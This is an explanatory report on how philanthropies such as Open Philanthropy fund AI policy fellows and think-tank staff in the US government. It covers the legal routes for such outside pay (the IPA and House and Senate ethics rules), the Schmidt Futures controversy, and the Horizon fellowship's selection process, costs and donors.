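# Policy fellowships and think tanks that place AI safety-minded staff in the US government

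## Who pays for AI policy staff in Washington, and why

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States government got their posts through private philanthropy. A foundation gives money to a nonprofit, which pays a specialist's salary for a year or two of work in a congressional office or federal agency. Foundations also pay for think tanks whose researchers later take government jobs. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a leading funder of both and regards advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe. Supporters say this funding brings in knowledge that the government has failed to hire for itself, while critics say it gives a few wealthy donors too much influence over the rules.

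### The shortage of technical staff

Congress cut much of its expertise in the 1990s. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science since the 1970s. Between 1994 and 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, lost nearly 35 percent of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 percent, as Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reported in 2023. The staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. Only 2 percent of congressional staff hold a doctorate, and poor pay keeps turnover high. A House member may employ at most 18 people to cover every subject. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* suggested lifting this cap.

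Kornberg and Kinsella illustrate the harm of thin congressional staffing with the "virtual fence" that Boeing built on the border between 2005 and 2011. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it, relying on Boeing's assurance that the technology was proven, but the fence did not work. They worry that outside advice often comes from people with an ideology or a financial stake. This concern applies to a philanthropy's fellows as well as to a company's lobbyists. Having few staff makes outside help more useful to Congress but also harder to check. Congress has since rebuilt some of its expertise, with GAO's science and technology team growing from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023.

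Federal agencies have more specialists but hire them slowly. Hiring usually takes about 100 days, and a security clearance takes two to six months or longer, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a new government recruitment scheme. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, of which just under 3 percent mentioned AI skills. The share had risen to around 8 percent by 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden that brought in about 250 people in its first year. The Trump administration then cut the workforce. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted nearly 378,000 federal employees who left in 2025 and about 127,000 who joined. Many of the new AI specialists were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss, though Brookings could not establish how many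 left.

Advocates of fellowships often cite the career choices of new AI PhDs. In 2024, 1.96 percent of those graduating in the United States and Canada went into government, compared with 62.75 percent into industry and 31.59 percent into universities, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a philanthropic adviser's case for supporting a fellowship, gives a lower figure for government of "less than 1%". Neither figure measures the shortage of policy staff very well, and low pay and slow hiring do more to explain it. Government's share has been below 5 percent since 2010, long before the current AI boom, and drafting a bill or an export rule seldom requires a doctorate in machine learning.

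The government's own scheme for hiring technologists, the US Tech Force, offers $150,000 to $200,000 a year and requires no degree, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. It aims to recruit about 1,000 people annually. Roughly thirty companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, have agreed to support it and may nominate their own employees, who must resign or take unpaid leave. But the scheme serves only the executive branch, and LawAI interprets its published plans to mean that most recruits will modernise computer systems. Congress, and much of the work of making AI policy, will therefore still depend on other sources of staff.

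### Earlier fellowships and the Schmidt case

Outside organisations have placed fellows in Congress for decades. The American Political Science Association's congressional fellowship dates from 1953, and APSA counts more than 2,200 alumni. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started one for scientists and engineers in 1973, and professional societies such as the American Physical Society sponsor fellows through it each year. When the AAAS programme turned thirty, the House passed a resolution crediting the fellows with "new insights and ideas" (AIP 2003). AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and an alumni network of 4,645. An objection to outside pay for government work as such would also apply to these programmes.

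TechCongress, founded by former House staffer Travis Moore, applies the same model to computer scientists and engineers. It had placed 140 people by February 2026, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a Roll Call column copied on QOSHE. Its safeguards are stricter than most. It accepts no corporate money, limits each funder to a quarter of its budget, takes no policy positions and serves both parties equally. Its donors include the Packard and Hewlett foundations. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* grant page, the ultimate aim is for both parties to hire technical staff themselves. The 25 percent limit is a useful yardstick because a fellowship started by one foundation will usually exceed it in the early years.

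Outside pay became a scandal when the donor had investments in the field. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, supported science and technology projects through a company called Schmidt Futures. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from nonprofits and universities but not from for-profit companies, so Schmidt Futures gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, which sponsored the fellows. One of them, a former Biden adviser, spent six weeks on a fellowship before becoming OSTP's acting chief of staff, according to press reports that Senator Chuck Grassley described in a letter to the office. He asked for the records of every such appointment (Grassley 2023).

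Schmidt held stakes in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. OSTP's then general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint about the conflict of interest. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) noted that the office's lawyers also urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship backed by Schmidt money. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of about 20 contributors to the Federation's project.

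The broadest accusation came from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. Its December 2022 report, *Working the Refs*, found at least 24 of the Federation's fellows in government and argued that many held positions where they could advance Schmidt's interests. For example, at least six fellows worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean-energy startups. These overlaps are fair grounds for suspicion and disclosure, but they are weak evidence of influence because the report identifies no decision that a fellow changed in Schmidt's favour.

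The two camps propose similar remedies. Winters wanted Congress to pay for its own AI oversight so that it would not have to rely on outsiders with conflicts of interest. Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI and biotechnology fellows. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that government needs permanent in-house capacity and that fellowships are too small to be the long-term solution.

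### Open Philanthropy and its reasons

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it had directed more than $4 billion, most of it from the couple, to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform. Other donors have become more important. Coefficient Giving (2025), the press release on the new name, reports that they gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025.

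Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Many later turned to humanity's long-term future and the danger that AI might displace people as the most powerful beings on the planet. Open Philanthropy funds the movement's organisations, and *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Matsakis thought effective altruism too narrow a guide for lawmakers. Other critics complain that the grantmaker's network neglects the harms AI is doing now, a criticism the Chronicle put to Zwetsloot.

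Coefficient Giving says it compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little other philanthropy goes to it) and tractability (how far more money would help). Coefficient Giving (2025), which announced the funder's new name, applies a familiar argument about market failure to AI. A company that advances the technology is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people, so competing firms will spend too little on safety. The funder says markets and governments both leave such gaps, and it sees only a "narrow window" for putting technical and policy safeguards in place. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field had few other donors. One can accept the economics and still dispute the size of the risk, or doubt that a private foundation should correct the market failure.

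Funders support AI policy staff in Washington in two main ways. They can pay a fellow's salary, usually through an intermediary, while a host office directs the fellow's daily work. Open Philanthropy did this when it incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Funders can also pay for a think tank. In February 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, led by Jason Matheny, a former director of the intelligence agencies' research organisation. Think tank staff publish analysis and gain knowledge and contacts that make them attractive to an administration. If they then join the government as ordinary employees, the government chooses and pays them, and the donor is less closely connected to their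 work than to that of a fellow on a stipend.

### What "safety-aligned" can mean

Journalists and critics often describe the people who enter government by these routes as safety-aligned, meaning that they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want policy to reduce the risk. The label conflates the funder's aim in making a grant, the beliefs of the person whose salary it pays, and the positions that person takes in office. A grant page can establish the funder's aim, but evidence of the person's beliefs has to come from what they have written or said, and evidence of their positions from the office's memos, drafts and votes.

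Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of the Horizon fellowship, and concern about AI is a large part of why it funds policy work. But one early Horizon fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks, getting test kits to households. (Open Philanthropy also has a programme on pandemics, so the work did fit some of its interests.) The grant is not evidence of what this fellow thought about AI. Horizon has had other backers too, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and it would be odd to assume that a fellow shares the opinions of all of them. Fellows also don't always choose their subject. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up working in the office of the Speaker of the House.

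Zwetsloot says that Horizon gives its fellows no policy positions and turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes. Even if this is true, critics can still have a point, because a funder need not instruct anyone if the programme attracts and selects people who already share the funder's outlook. Such selection would make safety-aligned beliefs more common among fellows than among other staff, and it is worth testing for. But it would be weak evidence of what any one fellow believes, and weaker evidence of what they did at work, where a supervisor sets the tasks. An official's policy positions are also ambiguous evidence of their beliefs. For example, an official may favour limits on chip sales to China because they fear its army, and have no view about runaway AI.

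### Four grades of evidence for influence

Claims that placed staff shaped a policy vary a great deal in strength. It helps to sort them by what they assert.

| Grade | The claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The person held a relevant post while the office was making the policy | Dated staff lists, fellowship rosters or disclosure forms |
| Participation | The person worked on that policy | Drafts, emails, meeting records, or accounts from named colleagues |
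| Adoption | The policy contains the person's text or proposal | An earlier, dated version that matches, and grounds for ruling out a common source |
| Counterfactual influence | Policy would have been different without the person or the funded work | Good evidence of what the office would otherwise have done |

Holding a government post is neither necessary nor sufficient for influencing policy. A think-tank researcher may see a proposal adopted without ever holding one, and a fellow may attend every meeting without affecting any decision.

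Most public criticism of outside-paid staff, such as the Tech Transparency Project's count of 24 fellows, shows only that they work in government. Grassley's letter went further by asking OSTP for job duties, the written agreements behind each assignment and the office's communications with the Federation, which would show what the staff took part in. Congress is harder to study because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover it.

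Adoption can be measured fairly precisely when both the proposed text and the final bill are available. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee invited comments on an environmental justice bill through an online platform, and Kornberg and Kinsella report that about half of the comments made it into the final text. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body that Schmidt chaired, made a vaguer claim in 2021, when it announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". "Inspired" might mean that a bill copied a clause or only that it loosely resembled the commission's work. Winters, a stern critic of the commission, repeated the claim as proof of its power. Funders and their opponents both have reasons to overstate influence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

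Counterfactual influence is the hardest to establish. Zwetsloot said the new office running the Covid programme might otherwise have struggled to fill the role. That is plausible, but Zwetsloot heads the organisation that supplied the fellow, and the department's hiring records would be better evidence. Kornberg and Kinsella cite a study in which bills that used research language were 82 percent more likely to become law, but sponsors who cite research may simply be better at passing bills. Stronger evidence would be a proposal that nobody else was making, an official with no stake in the matter who confirms the influence, or a policy that changed course when one person arrived or left. Coefficient Giving, the funder, acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating when the goal is to lower the chance of catastrophe, and it relies more on intermediate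 goals and qualitative judgement.

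## How an outside organisation can lawfully pay a government worker

Under section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, it is an offence for an executive branch official to take a salary for government work from a private source, or for anyone to pay one. A university or think tank can therefore pay someone who works in a federal agency only under an exception. The main exception for such organisations is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The House and Senate have separate rules for their offices.

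### An IPA assignment, step by step

The Act lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Companies such as Schmidt Futures do not qualify. A foundation that mainly gives grants probably would not qualify either, but a think tank that advises agencies easily would.

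The agency that wants the person first checks the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status, then certifies the nonprofit as eligible. Under the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, this certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it. If one agency reads the definition of an eligible organisation generously, the others can therefore accept the nonprofit too.

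The person must agree to the assignment and must already have worked in a "career position" at the home organisation for at least 90 days, so a nonprofit cannot immediately lend a new hire to an agency. It is less clear whether a fellowship of one or two years counts as a career position, because the regulation that carries out the Act, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), uses the term without defining it.

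Before the assignment begins, the agency, the home organisation and the employee sign a written agreement. OPM tells agencies to include the assignment's goals, the benefit to each organisation, how the employee will be supervised, how costs will be split and which conflict-of-interest laws apply. The agreement is therefore good evidence of what the employee was supposed to do.

Agencies rarely advertise these posts. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, and found that they most often arranged assignments through existing partnerships or professional acquaintances. Officials liked the speed, which is understandable given how slowly agencies normally hire. But recruiting through acquaintances favours people from well-connected institutions, whoever funds them.

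An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency may extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home organisation for at least 12 months. A break of 60 days or less does not interrupt the four years. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person stops being employed by the home organisation.

Assignees can hold senior posts and work on policy. One university scholar whose agreement GAO reviewed was an assistant director at the Energy Department, analysing nuclear weapons, arms control and intelligence. Assignees may lead projects, hand out tasks and set deadlines, but OPM bars them from rating, disciplining or rewarding federal staff. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs, since the programme is not meant to help people change careers. This is in tension with fellowships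 intended to start people on careers in government.

### Who bears the cost

An agency can appoint an assignee as a temporary federal employee, or take the person on detail, in which case they stay on their home organisation's payroll.

| Arrangement | Who issues the pay | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The agency | The government, apart from some benefits |
| Detail with full reimbursement | The home organisation | The government |
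| Detail with partial reimbursement | The home organisation | Both |
| Detail without reimbursement | The home organisation | The home organisation and its funders |

A report that a nonprofit "pays the salary" of an official could describe any of the three kinds of detail. Only the agreement or the payment records show whether private money covered the cost. OPM advises that the organisation benefiting more should pay more, but lets the two sides negotiate.

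In practice the government often pays. GAO reviewed 53 agreements, and in 25 of them agencies had repaid the home organisation in full. It picked the agreements to show a range of arrangements, so the proportion may not hold across the government. The Energy Department asks home organisations to carry at least 15 percent of salary and benefits. Seven of its nine incoming agreements in the sample met that goal, saving the department about $33,000 per agreement. NASA tried a similar rule with a 10 percent share but dropped it in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with could not afford to contribute. Senator Ted Cruz's description of the programme as a source of talent "at no cost" to agencies, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), applies only to details that agencies do not reimburse.

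Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House on a reimbursed detail from Georgetown's CSET, where he directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had already joined the administration and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to bring him in. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government repaid the university at the end of each month, according to Freedom of Information Act records used in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

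Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's White House work, which included the chip export controls. He still had a connection to Open Philanthropy, because he remained a Georgetown employee and its grants had supported the think tank he came from. But this evidence does not show that a donor paid his government salary. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that President Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

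The law on unreimbursed details appears to contradict itself. Title 5 of the U.S. Code subjects an assignee on detail to section 209, the ban on outside salaries, but the same provision lets the home organisation pay the assignee "with or without reimbursement". The most natural reading is that the home organisation may continue the assignee's regular pay, but a bonus from anyone else for doing the government job would be illegal. If so, a donor who wants to support an assignee has to give the money to the home organisation.

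### What the conflict-of-interest law tests

Assignees must obey most of the ethics laws that bind other federal employees. They may not represent outside parties in dealings with the government, disclose confidential information or solicit political contributions, and some restrictions continue after they leave. The most important rule for disputes about donors is section 208 of Title 18, which makes it a crime for employees to work on certain matters in which they have a financial interest.

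The offence has several parts. The official must take part "personally and substantially", for example by making a decision, giving advice or recommending a course of action. The work must concern a particular matter, such as a contract, a claim or an application, and the broader a policy is, the harder it is to fit into this category. The official must also know that someone on the following list has a financial interest in the matter:

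- the official, or the official's spouse, minor child or general partner
- an organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- a person or organisation with which the official is negotiating, or has arranged, a future job

GAO adds that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. An assignee on detail is still an employee of the home organisation, so the rule covers that organisation's finances. Buchanan, for example, would have needed a waiver to work on a particular matter that directly affected Georgetown's finances.

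Section 208's list does not include donors to the employer. Suppose a foundation funds a think tank, and the foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company. A researcher from the think tank goes on detail to an agency and advises on a rule that would raise the value of those shares. The donor's shares would not trigger section 208. It would apply if the think tank itself owned some of the shares, or if the researcher were discussing a job with the foundation or the company. The think tank could gain if its donor got richer and gave more, but the size and timing of any later gift are uncertain, so that gain fits poorly with the requirement of a direct and predictable effect.

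Section 208 also does not treat shared beliefs as a conflict of interest. If an assignee and a donor to the assignee's employer both think advanced AI is dangerous, the assignee has no conflict under the section unless one of the listed financial interests is at stake. An assignee can therefore comply fully with the law and still have the kind of tie that worries critics.

An official with a disqualifying interest may still work on a matter if the person who appointed them decides in writing, in advance, that the interest is too small to affect their work. The agency must release a copy of that decision on request, though it may redact some of it. Financial disclosure requirements depend on the assignee's role. An assignee in a post designated for public disclosure must file a public report if they will serve more than 60 days in a year. An assignee with ad hoc duties generally does not have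 to, though the agency may require a confidential report.

### Fellows in congressional offices

The IPA does not appear to cover fellows in the offices of members of Congress or committees, although some press accounts say that it also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. The Act's definition of a federal agency, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no House or Senate offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but its regulation only repeats the statutory list. An IPA assignee could work at the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, but a fellow in a senator's office needs some other legal authority.

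In 1977 the House decided that private parties should not pay for its official business, and its ethics committee soon applied the rule to donated labour as well as money. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships that are "primarily of educational benefit" to the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. An organisation independent of the congressional office must run the programme. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for them.

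The manual defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career programme who continues to receive their usual pay from an employer. This definition fits a scientist on leave from a laboratory better than someone who joins a new fellowship and lives on its stipend. But one of the manual's worked examples approves a visiting fellow whose only income is a stipend from an educational programme, so a stipend does not seem to be an obstacle in itself.

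The educational test is harder to reconcile with the usual defence of these fellowships, which is that Congress lacks expertise and fellows supply it. The House allows fellows on the ground that the experience mainly benefits them. A placement can supply expertise and still mainly benefit the fellow, but an office's claim to the exception weakens as it depends more on the fellow to do the work of its regular staff.

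House offices must not give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In another of the manual's examples, a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on company pay, as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. According to the manual, fellows should follow the rules for House employees, but the House cannot technically enforce those rules against people it does not employ. The House Ethics Committee therefore recommends that offices require fellows to follow them.

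Under Senate Ethics Committee (2021) rules, anyone who works in the Senate on a fellowship sponsored by an outside entity, such as a foundation, counts as a fellow. The supervising senator decides whether the programme is primarily educational. Fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the "company or industry" that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. It is uncertain how far this rule restricts fellows funded by charitable foundations, because a foundation is not a company or, in the ordinary sense, an industry.

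Section 208 does not fill these gaps, because it covers the executive branch and not Congress.

### What the public can find out

No central list shows who is working in federal agencies under the IPA. GAO found that the Energy Department's own records listed 53 people brought in from outside between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's personnel database listed one. OPM requires agencies to report assignments made by appointment but not those made by detail, and all four departments and agencies in the study used only details. The Defense Department could not tell whether some of its own components had any assignees.

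GAO recommended that OPM clarify what assignees may do as supervisors and collect complete data on details. OPM accepted the first recommendation, and its guidance now contains the limits on rating and disciplining staff. OPM rejected the second, arguing that new reporting would burden agencies and discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM could ask agencies for their lists at regular intervals, as GAO had done with little trouble outside the Defense Department. GAO's reply seems right, since agencies must keep the agreements anyway.

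The written rules did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. As of 9 June 2026, the IPA regulation had last been amended in 2012. The regulation let OPM request reports from agencies but set no schedule for them. Outsiders who want to know the terms of an assignment must usually ask the agency or file a records request, as the Examiner did for Buchanan.

Senate Rule 41, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires supervisors to report anyone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay. The office must file a form giving the source and amount of the pay when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. POGO examined 442 forms from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent omitted the source and about 14 percent omitted the amount. The House has no similar requirement, as POGO's *Insidious and Totally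 Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* notes, so what the public learns about a House fellow's pay depends largely on what the sponsor chooses to publish.

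## How the Horizon fellowship selects, trains and places people

The Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes its fellows' pay, its timetable and many of its placements, so outsiders can trace this route into government more closely than most others. The fellowship started inside Open Philanthropy, and its early documents describe the kind of person the funder wanted.

### From a foundation's project to a separate institute

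Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for the Horizon fellowship while recruiting for CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and CSET found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot wanted to send the technologists somewhere to learn policy but knew of few programmes. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no tax-exempt organisation to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy housed the project at first, as he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

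Open Philanthropy took applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship until 15 September 2021, for placements starting in 2022. The programme was meant to "grow the community of people" working where US policy met the foundation's longtermist work, according to *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.) The first cohort had 15 fellows. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records $2,869,940 in funding for them, or about $191,000 per fellow. The money went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations and the costs of running the programme, although press accounts call it Horizon's seed grant.

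Zwetsloot and Joan Gass set up Horizon as an independent nonprofit in 2022, with Zwetsloot as executive director and Gass as managing director. They were its only employees that year, and Helen Toner, also of CSET, was the third board member. Horizon took over the fellowship from Open Philanthropy partway through a recruitment round. Open Philanthropy advertised the 2023 fellowships under its own name in August 2022, but Horizon screened and reviewed the applications, according to its tax filing for 2022, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, a nonprofit data site.

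Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said that Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the foundation, and he denied that it had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. His remarks appear in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile summary of a Politico investigation. The foundation kept some formal control at first. For the 2023 placements, a second term required the agreement of the foundation, the fellow and the host, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page. The foundation's published selection criteria also applied to the first two cohorts, regardless of who read the applications. The foundation has since closed its own programme.

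### Applying

Someone who wanted to join the 2027 cohort had to apply by 30 August 2026. The process consists of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to the call for applications in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants choose the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, and Horizon sorts them into three levels:

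- Junior fellows typically have less than three years' full-time experience and no PhD. They can work only at think tanks.
- Fellows typically have at least three years' relevant experience or a PhD.
- Senior fellows, a level that Horizon added for 2027, typically have at least 12 years' experience and have led teams or organisations.

Applicants need no policy experience. They must be eligible to work in the United States, and non-citizens have fewer options because many executive branch posts require a security clearance.

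*Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, which Open Philanthropy posted in August 2022, is franker than later calls for applications about how selectors weigh applicants. It ranks "fit" and soft skills above knowledge, on the grounds that a training course can teach how committees work but can't easily change someone's personality. It also says that people in Washington define "technology expertise" more loosely than people in San Francisco, so someone from health technology could usually present their experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity. The 2027 call lists historians and lawyers among past fellows, alongside engineers and data scientists. This complicates the usual case for the fellowship, because some fellows supply technical knowledge that an office lacks, while others are capable generalists who have studied the subject. A count of fellows does not distinguish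 between the two groups.

### Training and finding a host

Training for the 2027 cohort runs from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then meet dozens of technology policy specialists during a weekend in Washington. The first cohort's course lasted eight weeks. Open Philanthropy lengthened it to ten weeks for 2023, with two or three evening sessions a week and seven to ten hours of remote work, and ten weeks is still the standard.

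Fellows bound for Congress originally moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation, then had three weeks to find an office to join. They were paid throughout. Horizon now uses the same process for every track.

Matching takes place in April and May, and fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them to hiring managers, comments on their application materials and helps them practise for interviews, but the host decides whether to accept a fellow. In the early rounds, fellows who found no host within the matching period had to leave the programme, though few have failed to find one. Horizon says that most fellows receive several offers. Older fellowships were similarly popular with hosts. According to Open Philanthropy's original programme page, TechCongress fellows averaged seven offers each in 2020, and about 100 offices wanted one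 of 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. High demand is some evidence that offices value the fellows, but an office also has little reason to refuse a full-time worker who costs it little or nothing.

### The placement and the next job

Most placements begin in the summer. Horizon provides the salary and benefits, and the host directs and supervises the work. The first term lasts six months for junior fellows and 12 months for others. Fellows can renew once, for a total of up to one year for junior fellows and two years for others. They may change hosts between terms, for example by spending the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

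During placements, the early programme offered mentoring, further training and regular cohort meetings with senior policy figures. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon checks in with fellows occasionally and helps them find permanent work. The funder cares more about this help with permanent work than about giving a busy office a year of extra help. In *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a question-and-answer session from August 2021, the organisers said that much of the value of such programmes came from moving fellows into careers that included time in government.

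### What a fellow-year costs

The table shows the total Horizon or its predecessor offered one person for a year, including the maximum relocation payment. The 2026 terms come from a listing on Grantable, a database of grants and nonprofits.

| Cohort and level | Salary | Health care or benefits | Professional development | Relocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 fellow | $105,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $126,000 |
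| 2026 junior fellow | $75,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $96,000 |
| 2026 fellow | $113,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $134,000 |
| 2027 junior fellow | $78,000 | $17,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $101,000 |
| 2027 fellow | $130,000 | $17,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $153,000 |
| 2027 senior fellow | $190,000 or more | $17,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $213,000 or more |

On the 2026 terms, one fellow costs about $134,000 a year, or $131,000 if the fellow already lives in Washington. These figures cover only pay and allowances, not recruitment, training, Horizon's own staff or any payroll taxes. If all 35 people in the 2026 cohort were full fellows and served one year, the total would be about $4.7 million. It would be lower if some were junior fellows and higher if some renewed.

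In 2023 Zwetsloot said Horizon kept pay modest because it wanted people who would later accept government salaries, and high stipends would attract people who wouldn't. The 2027 terms fit that reasoning less well. The standard salary has risen by 15 percent in a year, and the senior salary of at least $190,000 is near the top of the range that the government's US Tech Force offers. Horizon expects senior fellows to lead teams' work and advise senior decision-makers, so it is also paying for access to more influential posts than before.

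### Who pays for Horizon

Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 in general support. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of donors drawn from tax filings, and press accounts date the grant to 2023, but Horizon seems to have had the money by the end of 2022. Its income that year was $11,937,990, exactly the sum of this grant and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and it ended the year with $11.8 million in cash. On these figures, all of Horizon's income in its first year came from funders tied to Open Philanthropy.

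The later donors are harder to identify. In 2024 Horizon took in $13.1 million, about $10.9 million of it from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts while the public filing names only the manager. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages such funds, gave $6.5 million. Grantable lists that gift under 2022, but Horizon's income that year was too small to include it. Donors listed under their own names gave much less. They include the Guardian of Angels Foundation ($250,000 over two years), Giving What We Can, an effective altruist charity ($104,741), and the Packard Foundation ($75,000).

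Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum. This may be true, but it cannot be confirmed from the filings because most of the money since 2022 has come through intermediaries. Good Ventures and the Action Fund supplied about 41 percent of Horizon's total income from 2022 to 2024, well above TechCongress's 25 percent limit. However, Horizon ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, nearly four times the $5.2 million it spent that year, so it can afford to refuse a donor who makes demands, as its policy requires.

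Horizon also gives money to other fellowship organisations. Cause IQ, another database, records $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. According to Impala, which tracks grantmakers, these make up about three-quarters of Horizon's recorded giving. Horizon's grants fell from about $1.1 million in 2023 to $147,000 in 2024. The filings describe the Federation and TechCongress grants as "fellowship" grants but don't specify whether they paid for Horizon's own fellows or for the recipients' programmes. In either case, Horizon's donors may fund part of the pay of someone with a Federation or TechCongress title, so a count of Horizon fellows can miss some of the people its money supports.

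### How many fellows, and where they went

Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026, when it was preparing another 35, its largest cohort so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). If the 80 include the original 15, the three cohorts in between averaged about 22 people each.

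Judging by the August 2022 call, most of the first cohort went to think tanks. The call lists seven think tanks, including CSET, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, and three parts of the executive branch: the Department of Defense, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It lists no congressional offices. More fellows went to Congress later. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported placements at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House, but gave no totals for the executive branch or think tanks.

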